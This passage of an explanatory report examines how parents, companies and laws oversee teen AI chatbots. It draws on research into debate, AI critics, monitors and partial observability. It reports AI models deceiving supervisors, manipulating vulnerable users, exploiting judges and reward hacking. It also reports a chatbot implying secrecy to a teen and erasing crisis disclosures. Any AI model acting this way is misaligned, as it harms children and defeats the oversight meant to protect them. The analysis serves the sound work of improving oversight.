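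The percentages are of little use for predicting how well parents would do, because the Guards could read the argument or the code, while a parent sees a list of ten topics. A cleverer parent with the same list would hardly do better. But the games show that the success of oversight depends heavily on the procedure. In Debate, better judges did better, and better debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Companies might therefore help parents more by changing what they can examine than by giving them advice.

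### Debate, and relying on one adviser

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants. Each participant chose which of two statements about a scientific or technical subject was true, read a debate in which two copies of the same AI model defended opposite statements, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

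That isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject, so the gain shows that debate can correct mistaken people, not that it makes them experts.

Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. Their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Some earlier experiments suggest why. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that weak AI judges did slightly better with one adviser than with a debate when the adviser was right, but much worse when it was wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their mistakes in an earlier consultancy experiment because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

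A parental dashboard resembles consultancy, since one company decides what to tell the parent about its own product. The company can obscure the evidence without arguing for anything, by leaving out the chatbot's replies.

Nadia's mother could instead have two models debate, one arguing that the chatbot has been good for Nadia and the other that it has drawn her away from her friends. Debate seems to suit supervisors who lack access to what they are judging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, review experiments in which judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Debate beat consultancy in these experiments, but its advantage shrank when the judges could see the text too, so the debaters apparently helped mainly by bringing up the right passages.

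The passages Nadia's mother needs to see are the ones in which Nadia writes about her friends. Quoting them in a debate informs her mother but intrudes on Nadia's privacy. If the debaters quote nothing, her mother has only two unsupported opinions to go on. They could quote only the chatbot, but a reply such as "your friends don't deserve you" reveals much of what Nadia wrote.

There is also no fact that would settle whether 75 minutes a night is too much for Nadia, whereas in Carro's experiment one statement was true and the other was false. A debate could still help her mother with narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot ever suggested that Nadia make up with her friend.

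Carro also found that accuracy rose most, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when several people judged a debate and cast weighted votes. This is some reason to involve a second adult in difficult judgments, although OpenAI and Meta allow only one adult to supervise each teenager.

### A critic for the chatbot's replies

Elasky and colleagues also tested a simpler setup than a full debate, in which one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The second model's critique improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument added nothing.

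The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of simply accepting them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and every problem had an answer that a computer could verify. But both conditions plausibly apply to human supervisors too.

Suppose a critic read Nadia's chats and told her mother that the chatbot had agreed three times that week that Nadia's friends didn't deserve her, and had never suggested talking to them. No current report gives a parent anything this useful. The critic would probably meet the first condition, since it has read the chats and her mother hasn't. Her mother would struggle to meet the second because she can't check the claim herself without the transcript, though she could ask Nadia, or the critic could attach the three sentences. Without a check like this, she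 has to trust the critic, as the judges did when the critic was no help.

Access alone wouldn't guarantee careful checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI programming agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign of failure. They often missed these mistakes but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the mistakes. A parent who skims a fluent, kindly worded conversation could easily miss problems in the same way.

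An AI critic can also narrow what the parent looks for. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which is about reviewing scientific papers, suggests that a detailed AI critique can influence which problems human supervisors focus on. For example, a parent who receives three well-argued warnings about late nights may not think to ask whether the child is eating.

### Breaking the question into parts

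Nadia's mother could replace "Is this chatbot good for my daughter?" with smaller questions. How late does Nadia chat? Does the chatbot encourage her to see other people? Does it suggest a hotline when she sounds desperate? Software could answer these with counts, without showing her mother any messages, so this method protects Nadia's privacy better than debate does.

Splitting the oversight of an AI companion into smaller checks leaves a parent with results that are hard to combine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that the smaller tasks still require judgment, and that existing methods can't recombine answers that are uncertain and related. Suppose three checks each suggest a 20% chance of a serious problem. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one problem is about 49%. If all three are reacting to the same run of late nights, it may still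 be only 20%. A parent who sees three warnings can't tell whether they are independent or have the same cause.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that small questions can also lose their context. A test reported by the Youth AI Safety Institute illustrates this, though the institute was not making this point. When the tester told ChatGPT, "My friends think I talk to you too much," part of its answer was "You don't have to stop talking to me." Software that saw only this sentence might rate it friendly and harmless, but in Nadia's sixth week it would be a reason to worry.

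Researchers have also tried having an AI handle the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this approach on fact-checking. Meta's policy of alerting parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous is somewhat similar, but the alert omits the words that made the intent ambiguous.

### Rewarding what the supervisor can see

All these methods try to give the supervisor more evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to an AI system when the supervisor still sees only part of what the system does, a condition the paper calls partial observability.

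In one example, an AI assistant installs software, and a person rates its work from a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so a clean log could mean that it hid a failure or that it never tried the installation. If the person isn't suspicious enough, training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. If the person is very suspicious, the assistant learns to fill the log with details that the person would rather not read, to show that it did the work.

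The researchers define both failures precisely. Let G be the true value of what happened and G_obs the value the person assigns after seeing only part of it. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is the same thing in reverse. The definitions compare a system with a reference system, which in the main theorem is one that behaves as well as possible:

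- **Deceptive inflation:** the system has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also scores better with the person.
- **Overjustification:** the system has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but its true performance is worse.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It applies when training finds a system that looks as good as possible but isn't actually the best, and the best system looks worse. The trained system must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

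#### Two chatbots and one dashboard

Suppose two chatbots each talk with 100 teenagers for a week, and ten teenagers in each group have a crisis. The first chatbot, Candid, asks questions when a teenager's mood worsens, and eight of the ten say enough to trigger an alert to their parents. The second, Soothing, changes the subject, and only one of the ten does.

Suppose a week is worth 10 points if the teenager is fine, 4 if there is a crisis and the parent hears of it, and −20 if there is a crisis and nobody finds out. The parent sees only whether an alert arrived. If none did, the parent assumes a 2% chance of a hidden crisis and so scores the week at 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4.

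| | Candid | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who are fine | 90 | 90 |
| Crises that lead to an alert | 8 | 1 |
| Hidden crises | 2 | 9 |
| True average value | 8.92 | 7.24 |
| Average score from parents | 8.97 | 9.35 |
| Average overestimation error | 0.59 | 2.65 |

Parents prefer Soothing, although it leaves more than four times as many crises hidden. Compared with Candid, it shows deceptive inflation, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

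A moderately suspicious parent would make the same mistake. Parents would rate Soothing above the other chatbot unless they believed that at least one in five quiet weeks concealed a crisis, and the true figure for Soothing is about one in 11. They would score both chatbots correctly if they knew how each one behaved and reasoned perfectly from that, but the dashboard doesn't show how each one behaves.

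A parent with a linked account would have had no way to learn, for example, that ChatGPT had begun asking fewer questions in response to crisis prompts. Before ChatGPT for Teens came out, nearly every reply to the Youth AI Safety Institute's crisis prompts contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. A teenager who is asked no questions probably reveals less, which gives both the detector and the reviewer less information. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change to reduce alerts, and the replies also became about half as long, which may make them easier for a teenager in distress to read.

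Overjustification is also easy to imagine. If parents saw a weekly count of "safety reminders", a company could raise it by having its chatbot recommend a hotline to every teenager who complained about homework. The higher count would reassure parents, but teenagers would learn to skip the reminders.

Lang and colleagues tried to correct for partial observability by building the person's limited view into the training method. The corrected method found the best behavior in three of four small tests, while ordinary training found it in none. The correction requires knowing what the person believes after seeing each log, and parents' beliefs vary far too much for that. They also discuss a more practical approach that combines many cheap ratings based on partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on all the evidence. A company could pay clinicians to read whole conversations from consenting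 families, and give their judgments more weight than the reactions of parents who had seen only a dashboard.

### Whose approval counts

No company seems to say that it trains its chatbot on parents' feedback. Teenagers can give feedback more directly, while using the app. Deep in a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT showed two replies to one of the institute's testers, who was posing as a teenager, and prompted the tester to choose the preferred one. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it prompted another tester to rate the app. The institute does not say what OpenAI did with the answers.

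Parents' approval can still shape a chatbot through the decisions of the people who run it, because parents cancel subscriptions, switch off alerts and complain to journalists. If a company tested Candid and Soothing on two groups of families and kept the one with fewer complaints from parents, it would keep Soothing, without training any model on the complaints. A hidden crisis that later becomes public can push a company toward Candid, because it can do far more damage to the company than many annoying alerts, but by then a child has been harmed.

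### When only vulnerable users see the bad behavior

A chatbot trained on its users' approval may also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. When users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them to give in.

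The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward such replies. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

Standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear did not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

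This was a simulation with small models and conversations of one or two exchanges, and nobody has shown that a commercial companion treats lonely teenagers this way. The researchers argue that the result still matters because the same thing could happen if only a small share of real users rewarded harmful replies. Later studies of whether models game a supervisor's feedback have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 experiment in which models trained by debating before a weaker AI judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted.

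If a companion did behave this way, a parent who tried it out would see the behavior it shows to sensible adults. Other parents couldn't offer much reassurance either, because among 30 families chosen at random, there is a 55% chance that none has a child in the vulnerable 2%. The parent of such a child could find out how the companion treats that child only from the child's conversations.

### Reading a sample

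Parents who can open the chats on a child's phone won't read them all. Suppose a teenager has had 200 chats, two of which are harmful, and a parent reads some at random. If the parent reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one harmful chat is

P = 1 − [(200 − n) × (199 − n)] / (200 × 199)

The fraction is the chance that both harmful chats are among those the parent leaves unread.

| Chats read | Chance of finding at least one harmful chat |
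|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 155 | 95% |

A parent who reads ten of a child's 200 chats and finds nothing has learned very little about rare dangers. Sampling is better at detecting the chatbot's habits. If the chatbot had flattered the child inappropriately in 100 of the 200 chats, a sample of ten would almost certainly include an example.

These chances are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the parent recognizes every harmful chat they read. If parents recognized only 60% of them, reading 100 chats would succeed about half the time instead of three-quarters. The child may also have deleted the two harmful chats, and then even a parent who read every remaining chat would find nothing. A small sample also would not reveal a slow change like Nadia's.

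A parent can improve the chance of finding a harmful chat by choosing which ones to read. If both harmful chats took place after eleven at night, along with 38 harmless ones, reading ten of those 40 would find at least one harmful chat 44% of the time. Reading 50 chats at random gives about the same chance but exposes far more private conversations. A dashboard that showed the times of chats would let a parent choose this way. But a child who knew that a parent checked only late-night chats could have the important ones after school.

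### A second AI that reads everything

Software can check all 200 chats without anyone at home seeing the harmless ones. Existing detectors scan for a few dangers, and a fuller monitor could also assess the chatbot's replies and alert the parent only when something was wrong. If it detected 80% of harmful chats and its misses were independent, it would find at least one of the two harmful chats 96% of the time. For a parent who wants to protect the child's privacy, this is much better than reading a sample.

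The parent would then depend on the monitor, however, and would know as little about its mistakes as about the chatbot's.

The monitor is most likely to miss the same things as the chatbot if they are built on similar models. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 dangerous conversations. It recognizes the danger and responds well in 900 but overlooks it in the other 100. A monitor with similar weaknesses flags 95% of the 900 but only 20% of the 100. It flags 875 in all, so the company could truthfully report a sensitivity of 87.5%. But the monitor would miss 80 of the 100 conversations in which the chatbot gave the child no help.

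Current models have shown weaknesses that matter for this job. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws even though nobody was trying to fool them, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. Judging a research design differs from judging a conversation with a child, but both require noticing what is missing from a text that reads well.

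Arguments from other AI systems may not fix this. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be due to chance. Both AI judges started out far more accurate than the human participants, so they had less to gain. An AI monitor may be a better judge than most parents on some questions and still be hard to improve.

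Using a monitor in training can also make harm harder to detect. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one setting, the trained model had been telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. After the filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect. Similarly, a company that trained a companion until its monitor stopped flagging problems could end up with one that harmed children in ways the monitor didn't detect.

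The company that runs the monitor also has its own interests. As with summaries, the chatbot's own company has a reason to leave out the chatbot's mistakes. A separate company that sells monitoring to parents has the opposite incentive, because frequent alerts make its service seem worth paying for. It might also borrow its standards from the company it is supposed to check. OpenAI has released teen-safety policies for other developers to use, so another company's monitor could apply OpenAI's idea of what is harmful. However, outsiders can read and criticize published rules, unlike private ones.

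Parents can't test a monitor by staging conversations on their child's account without causing a false alarm, but an outside auditor could run such a test, whether or not the law required it.

### What chatbots tell children about supervision

A child's view of the supervision comes partly from the chatbot. In September 2026, a Youth AI Safety Institute tester used ChatGPT through an account registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent, with notifications on. ChatGPT described itself as nonjudgmental and said it wouldn't contact the parents.

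This may be accurate in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's staff decide on most alerts and the chatbot doesn't send them. A teenager would still take it as a promise of secrecy. ChatGPT may also lack information about whether an account is linked, in which case it should say so.

A false promise of privacy could make the alerts seem to work better for a while, because teenagers who believed it would confide more and the detector would have more to find. The gain would probably not last, because teenagers tell their friends when a parent finds out something they thought was private.

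The tester who described hearing voices and other symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking, also used a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult but replied that it had "removed those disclosures from memory".

"Memory" here means what ChatGPT can recall in later chats. Removing something from it doesn't necessarily delete OpenAI's records, so the teenager may wrongly believe that nobody can find the conversation. The chatbot may also start the next conversation without the information that the teenager had been hearing voices. If alerts depend on an account's history, as the institute suspects, erasing part of that history might make an alert less likely.

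OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says that ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, and be transparent by "setting clear expectations". It also lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior among the subjects that need extra care. According to the institute, OpenAI's rules say that ChatGPT should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. The institute concluded that erasing the disclosures broke this rule.

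ChatGPT sometimes follows the rule. In the same round of testing, it told a 13-year-old with signs of an eating disorder that it couldn't help her hide her body-checking from her mother. After ChatGPT for Teens came out, 94% of its replies to crisis prompts encouraged involving a trusted adult, up from 87% before. OpenAI says its rules describe how it intends the model to behave, which leaves room for this kind of inconsistency.

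The December announcement doesn't specify what ChatGPT should say when a teenager asks whether a parent will find out. The commitments to safety and transparency could seem to conflict here, because an honest answer may end the conversation with a suicidal teenager. A false reassurance may keep the teenager talking, but it would stop working after the first alert to a parent.

The institute wants OpenAI to treat a request to erase a crisis disclosure as a possible warning sign rather than a routine memory change. ChatGPT could decline the request, explain why, and ask whether the teenager is safe. Some teenagers would open a new account, but others might answer the question, which would give a reviewer more information than "I was joking" alone.

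## Who carries the duty: parents, companies and the law

Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, calls Meta's parent alerts "a step in the right direction" in its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026). But it argues that a company serious about preventing suicide would stop designing chatbots to encourage compulsive use and emotional attachment. On this view, Meta is asking parents to deal with a danger that its own product helped create.

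### Does a dashboard shift the responsibility?

Critics say that parents can't supervise well enough and that the product stays unsafe while they try. Torney and Radesky wrote that parental controls "don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them". Suppose a nightly time limit would spare 1,000 of a million teenagers some serious harm. Building it into the product would help all 1,000, but if parents had to switch it on and 10% did, it would help about 100, and probably fewer, since those parents may already have been enforcing a bedtime.

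Lack of skill is also a problem. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom saying that parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms". Even parents who have time to learn the settings can't rewrite the chatbot's replies.

Defenders answer that parents are responsible for their children and should be able to set rules. Families disagree about bedtimes, romance and religion, so no single default will suit them all. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose, who writes for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes blanket bans because they would cut children off from useful tools.

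OpenAI says its controls add to protections that every teenager gets. Its head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to make sure the product "is safe, even if you don't use parental controls" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI's record partly supports this. Almost a year after introducing parental controls, it added a stricter mode for all users it recognizes as teenagers, so offering a dashboard didn't stop it from improving the defaults.

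However, the defaults and the dashboard can fail together, because both depend on OpenAI recognizing that the user is a minor.

Much of the dispute goes away if each duty falls on whoever can carry it out. A parent can decide when the phone leaves the bedroom, and is usually the best person to sit with a frightened child. Only the company can change how the chatbot answers that child, find out how many alerts it misses, or correct its age estimates. People would still disagree about what the company owes a child whose parent does nothing, and a dashboard does not settle that question.

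### California's three attempts

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill about companion chatbots and vetoed another. The one he signed, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), gives parents no tools. It requires companies to publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and refer suicidal users to a crisis service. If companies know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images.

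The vetoed bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or drug use, or flattering a child at the expense of the child's safety. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Industry groups had made the same point using the example of healthy eating tips, which benefit most users but which someone with an eating disorder might take as encouragement. The chatbot has no information about the disorder unless the user mentions it. A company can make such replies rarer, but it could hardly show that its chatbot was incapable of them.

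Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064. A few months after the veto, it joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, although it had rated OpenAI's product "High Risk". The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required AI companies to give parents a way to learn that a child had expressed an intent to self-harm. It would also have required companies to publish child safety policies and undergo independent audits. Child-safety and civil society groups criticized both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee, and the two sponsors halted the measure.

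Legislators then used its framework for Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support. Most of the law's duties start in July 2027. The table compares the law with the two earlier bills, using the final text that GovBuddy published.

| | SB 243 (in force) | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental tools | No | No | Yes, and the company must promote them |
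| Parent alerts | No | No | One of two permitted responses to an imminent threat |
| Safe defaults | Break reminders | Only chatbots not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Limits on time, memory and notifications |
| Outside audits | No | No | By 2029, then every two years |
| Ban on companions for minors | No | Yes, for chatbots that fail the test | No, but parents can block under-16s |

Adam's Law keeps much of AB 1064's list of harms but requires companies only to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. A court can judge this by looking at what the company did. The long list includes a chatbot expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, and helping the child hide their use from parents.

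#### Limits that only a parent can lift

The law's most important change for families may be its defaults. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, gets no push notifications, and talks to a chatbot that doesn't draw on earlier conversations. The rule on memory is looser from age 16. If no parent has linked an account, the company can't change these settings. Children whose parents never open a dashboard therefore keep the strict settings, which addresses the complaint about adoption better than reminders could.

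The rule also gives teenagers a reason to link their accounts, since they need a parent to get more time. Some parents would link only to lift the limits, leaving the child with weaker defaults and an inattentive supervisor, though these parents could at least receive alerts. Teenagers also get a stronger reason to pretend to be adults.

To make it harder for children to lie about their age, the law requires a company to use the age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, unless it gives every user the children's protections. If the company can't get the age bracket, it must use another legal age check. A 13-year-old who told ChatGPT that they were 19 would be easier to identify, provided the phone has the right age. Entering the correct birth date when setting up a child's phone may therefore be one of the most useful things a parent can do.

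These limits would barely have affected Nadia, the invented 15-year-old. At 75 minutes a night, she would have had to take one break, and her total would have stayed below two hours. The rules on what a chatbot may say would matter more to her, because a chatbot that told her it alone understood her would probably violate them. No provision would require the company to tell her mother about the six weeks.

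#### When the duty to act begins

The law lets a company respond to threatened self-harm by either notifying parents or offering a crisis line, though Lecher and the office of Senator Padilla, the law's sponsor, both describe notifying parents as a requirement.

Either duty begins only once the company "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat, and the law sets no minimum sensitivity for the detector. A company whose software flagged half as many children would therefore owe fewer notices. The law's other duties discourage weak detection, since a company must assess the risks to children, reduce them, and keep a documented crisis protocol. But a parent whose child's crisis went undetected would have to show that the company's measures were unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that it identified a threat and failed to give notice.

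One provision addresses false promises of secrecy by requiring the company to tell children with linked accounts, clearly and in terms suited to their age, that it may notify a parent about signs of danger. It doesn't require the chatbot itself to answer correctly when a child asks about this, but a chatbot that promised to tell nobody would contradict the company's notice.

Parents may also be able to see what the dashboard withholds, because the law preserves their ability to request a child's personal information under California's privacy statute. It is unclear how far this ability extends to a 16-year-old's conversations, and using it would take away the privacy that topic lists are meant to protect.

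The changeover between the two laws seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's specific duties toward known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until July 1. Unless another statute covers that period, companies will have no statutory duty to remind a minor to take a break.

### Bans and the bills in Congress

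Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to keep minors off AI companions altogether. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed S 9051, which bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). A New York bill still needs the governor's approval after the legislature passes it, so passage alone did not create the ban described in the headline.

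The federal GUARD Act takes the same approach. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal authored bipartisan bill protecting children from AI chatbots*). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. It reached the Senate's calendar on May 11 (Congress Docket, *GUARD Act*, 2025).

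A ban spares parents from having to supervise a companion, at least on services that obey it. Torney recommended something close to one in 2025, asking companies to limit under-18s' access to companion features, including chats about mental health. But it is hard to decide what counts as a companion. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night. If a ban covers ChatGPT, teenagers lose the homework help as well. If it doesn't, lonely teenagers will use ChatGPT instead of a companion app, and their parents will still need some way to learn about a crisis. Parents whose teenagers move to a service that ignores the ban will get no alerts.

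Other bills in Congress give parents a larger role. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a July proposal that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June by senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Consistent with its demand for safe design, Fairplay helped two House members introduce the People-First Chatbot Act.

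The House and Senate disagree about how much to demand of companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reported that the House passed an online safety package by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators call essential. A duty of care makes a company answerable for foreseeable harm even if it offers every required tool, so it affects whether providing a dashboard is enough. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, including some about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* noted that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

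States have meanwhile introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, by Ambrose's count. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. It could also confuse parents, because a child's time limits might disappear when the family moved from California to another state.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's Children's Code, a set of data-protection standards for online services that children are likely to use, requires high privacy settings by default but doesn't require parental controls or alerts. If a service lets a parent monitor a child, it must give the child an obvious sign that monitoring is on, whatever the parent prefers. Meta's topic lists fit that principle fairly well because the teenager can see them too. The code doesn't ban companions for minors or make companies hire outside auditors.

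The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest to Fairplay's position. They treat tools for guardians as a complement to safe design and safe default settings, so a platform can't rely on parents alone. The guidelines aren't binding and contain no general ban on companions. They cover online platforms such as social networks, so they are more relevant to a chatbot inside Instagram than to one with its own app. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits only for the largest platforms.

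China's internet regulator proposed a much larger role for guardians in December 2025, in draft rules on human-like AI services. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The draft would also require something close to a parental dashboard, with which guardians could receive real-time risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters, and limit time and spending.

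### Parental controls in court

In lawsuits, families may accuse a company of failing to provide parental controls, and a company may cite such controls to argue that parents should have acted. Both arguments have come up in the case over Adam Raine's death. His parents asked the court to order parental controls, reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI has since introduced controls and alerts for linked accounts.

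OpenAI argued in its legal defense that Raine had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. This argument shifts responsibility in the way critics complain about. OpenAI doesn't check for that permission at sign-up, and a company that wants to rely on it should at least have to ask whether users have it.

The suit over the Character.AI chatbot that allegedly hinted a boy should kill his parents is different, because the parents did supervise. According to the California Legislature's summary of the allegations, their 17-year-old son, who has autism, had withdrawn from the family and lost about 20 pounds. His parents noticed how much time he spent with a chatbot and tried to limit it. The suit also alleges that the chatbot had encouraged him to cut himself. If the allegations are true, better reports would have helped these parents only partly, because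 they had already seen that something was wrong and the chatbot was undermining their efforts.

Sewell Setzer told a Character.AI character about his suicidal thoughts. The parental reports that the company later introduced would not have shown his mother what he said.

If Meta suggests that closer supervision would have prevented a harm, families can cite the company's own research, Project MYST, which found that supervision had little effect on compulsive use.

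Adam's Law will change these arguments in California. If a company breaks the law's rules on crises, defaults, parental controls or harmful replies and a child suffers actual harm as a result, the child, or a parent on the child's behalf, will be able to sue. Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. The law's duties add to those in other laws, so offering the required dashboard doesn't protect a company from a claim that its chatbot was dangerous.

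Companies may still argue that a parent who switched off the alerts, or ignored one, shares the blame. That could be reasonable if the alert was clear and arrived in time. It would be a weak argument if the parent had stopped reading alerts after several false alarms, because the company chose the threshold that produced them.

### What an outside auditor could check

Even a perfectly attentive parent sees only one child's account from outside and can't calculate an error rate from it. An auditor with access to the company's records could examine the whole system.

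| Question | What a parent sees | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector miss children in danger? | No alert, whatever the reason | Unflagged conversations and staged ones |
| How late are alerts? | When the alert arrived | When the child wrote, and when software and reviewers acted |
| Do reviewers dismiss real dangers? | Nothing | A second opinion on dismissed flags |
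| How many minors have adult accounts? | At most, their own child's | Age estimates for users whose ages are known |
| Did an update make replies worse? | Nothing | The same prompts on the old and new versions |

Torney and Radesky asked for several of these figures when ChatGPT for Teens came out, including how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send them. They warned that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

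Access to the detector's scores would make missed cases much easier to find. In the earlier example of a million linked teenagers, 150 of those in danger went unflagged, and a random search would have to check about 6,600 accounts to find one. Suppose 120 of the 150 had scores just below the threshold, along with 19,880 teenagers who were fine. An auditor who checked 2,000 of these 20,000 accounts would expect to find 12 children in danger, or one in every 167. The other 30 would still be almost impossible to find, at about one in every 32,000 accounts, so the auditor could establish a minimum number of missed cases but not a maximum.

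Staged conversations avoid that problem because the auditor knows how many crises were staged. If a company claimed a sensitivity of 90% but only 70 of 100 staged crises led to alerts, the true rate for such conversations would probably be between 60% and 78%, so the claim would be wrong for them. The auditor would have to hide the test accounts from the company's reviewers.

Outsiders can do some of this without a company's cooperation. Torney told the Senate that when Common Sense Media tested Meta AI in 2025 with prompts that clearly involved suicide or self-harm, it gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five. One tester, posing as a 14-year-old who had just threatened suicide, asked whether the conversation was private and was told that it was. But outside testers can't see whether the software flagged such a conversation, and a company can ignore the testers.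 Torney said that when his organization shared its findings before publication, only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch, not the staff responsible for safety.

A compulsory audit is harder to ignore, but the one in Adam's Law may not measure what parents most need to know. The auditor must report whether the company has adopted and followed suitable policies, and must describe the company's tests of its protections. The law doesn't require the auditor to stage test conversations or estimate how many children the alerts miss. A company with careful paperwork could therefore pass with a mediocre detector, particularly if it designed its own tests.

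The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The law has two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. One version bars the company from tying payment to the results and from hiring an auditor in which it has a financial interest. The other omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors itself.

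Parents will see only a high-level summary on the company's website. California's attorney general gets a longer summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The June draft described by the Assembly committee went further, with annual audits, full reports to the attorney general and a process for giving researchers anonymized data. Researchers could have used that data to compare companies. No parent can make that comparison, and separate summaries may not allow it.

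Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might reveal how to evade the detector. Audits also reduce children's privacy, because someone has to read what they wrote. The law lets companies require auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to copy material, and an auditor could check most conversations without seeing the child's name. Publishing an alert system's sensitivity, false-alarm rate and typical delay would not expose any child.

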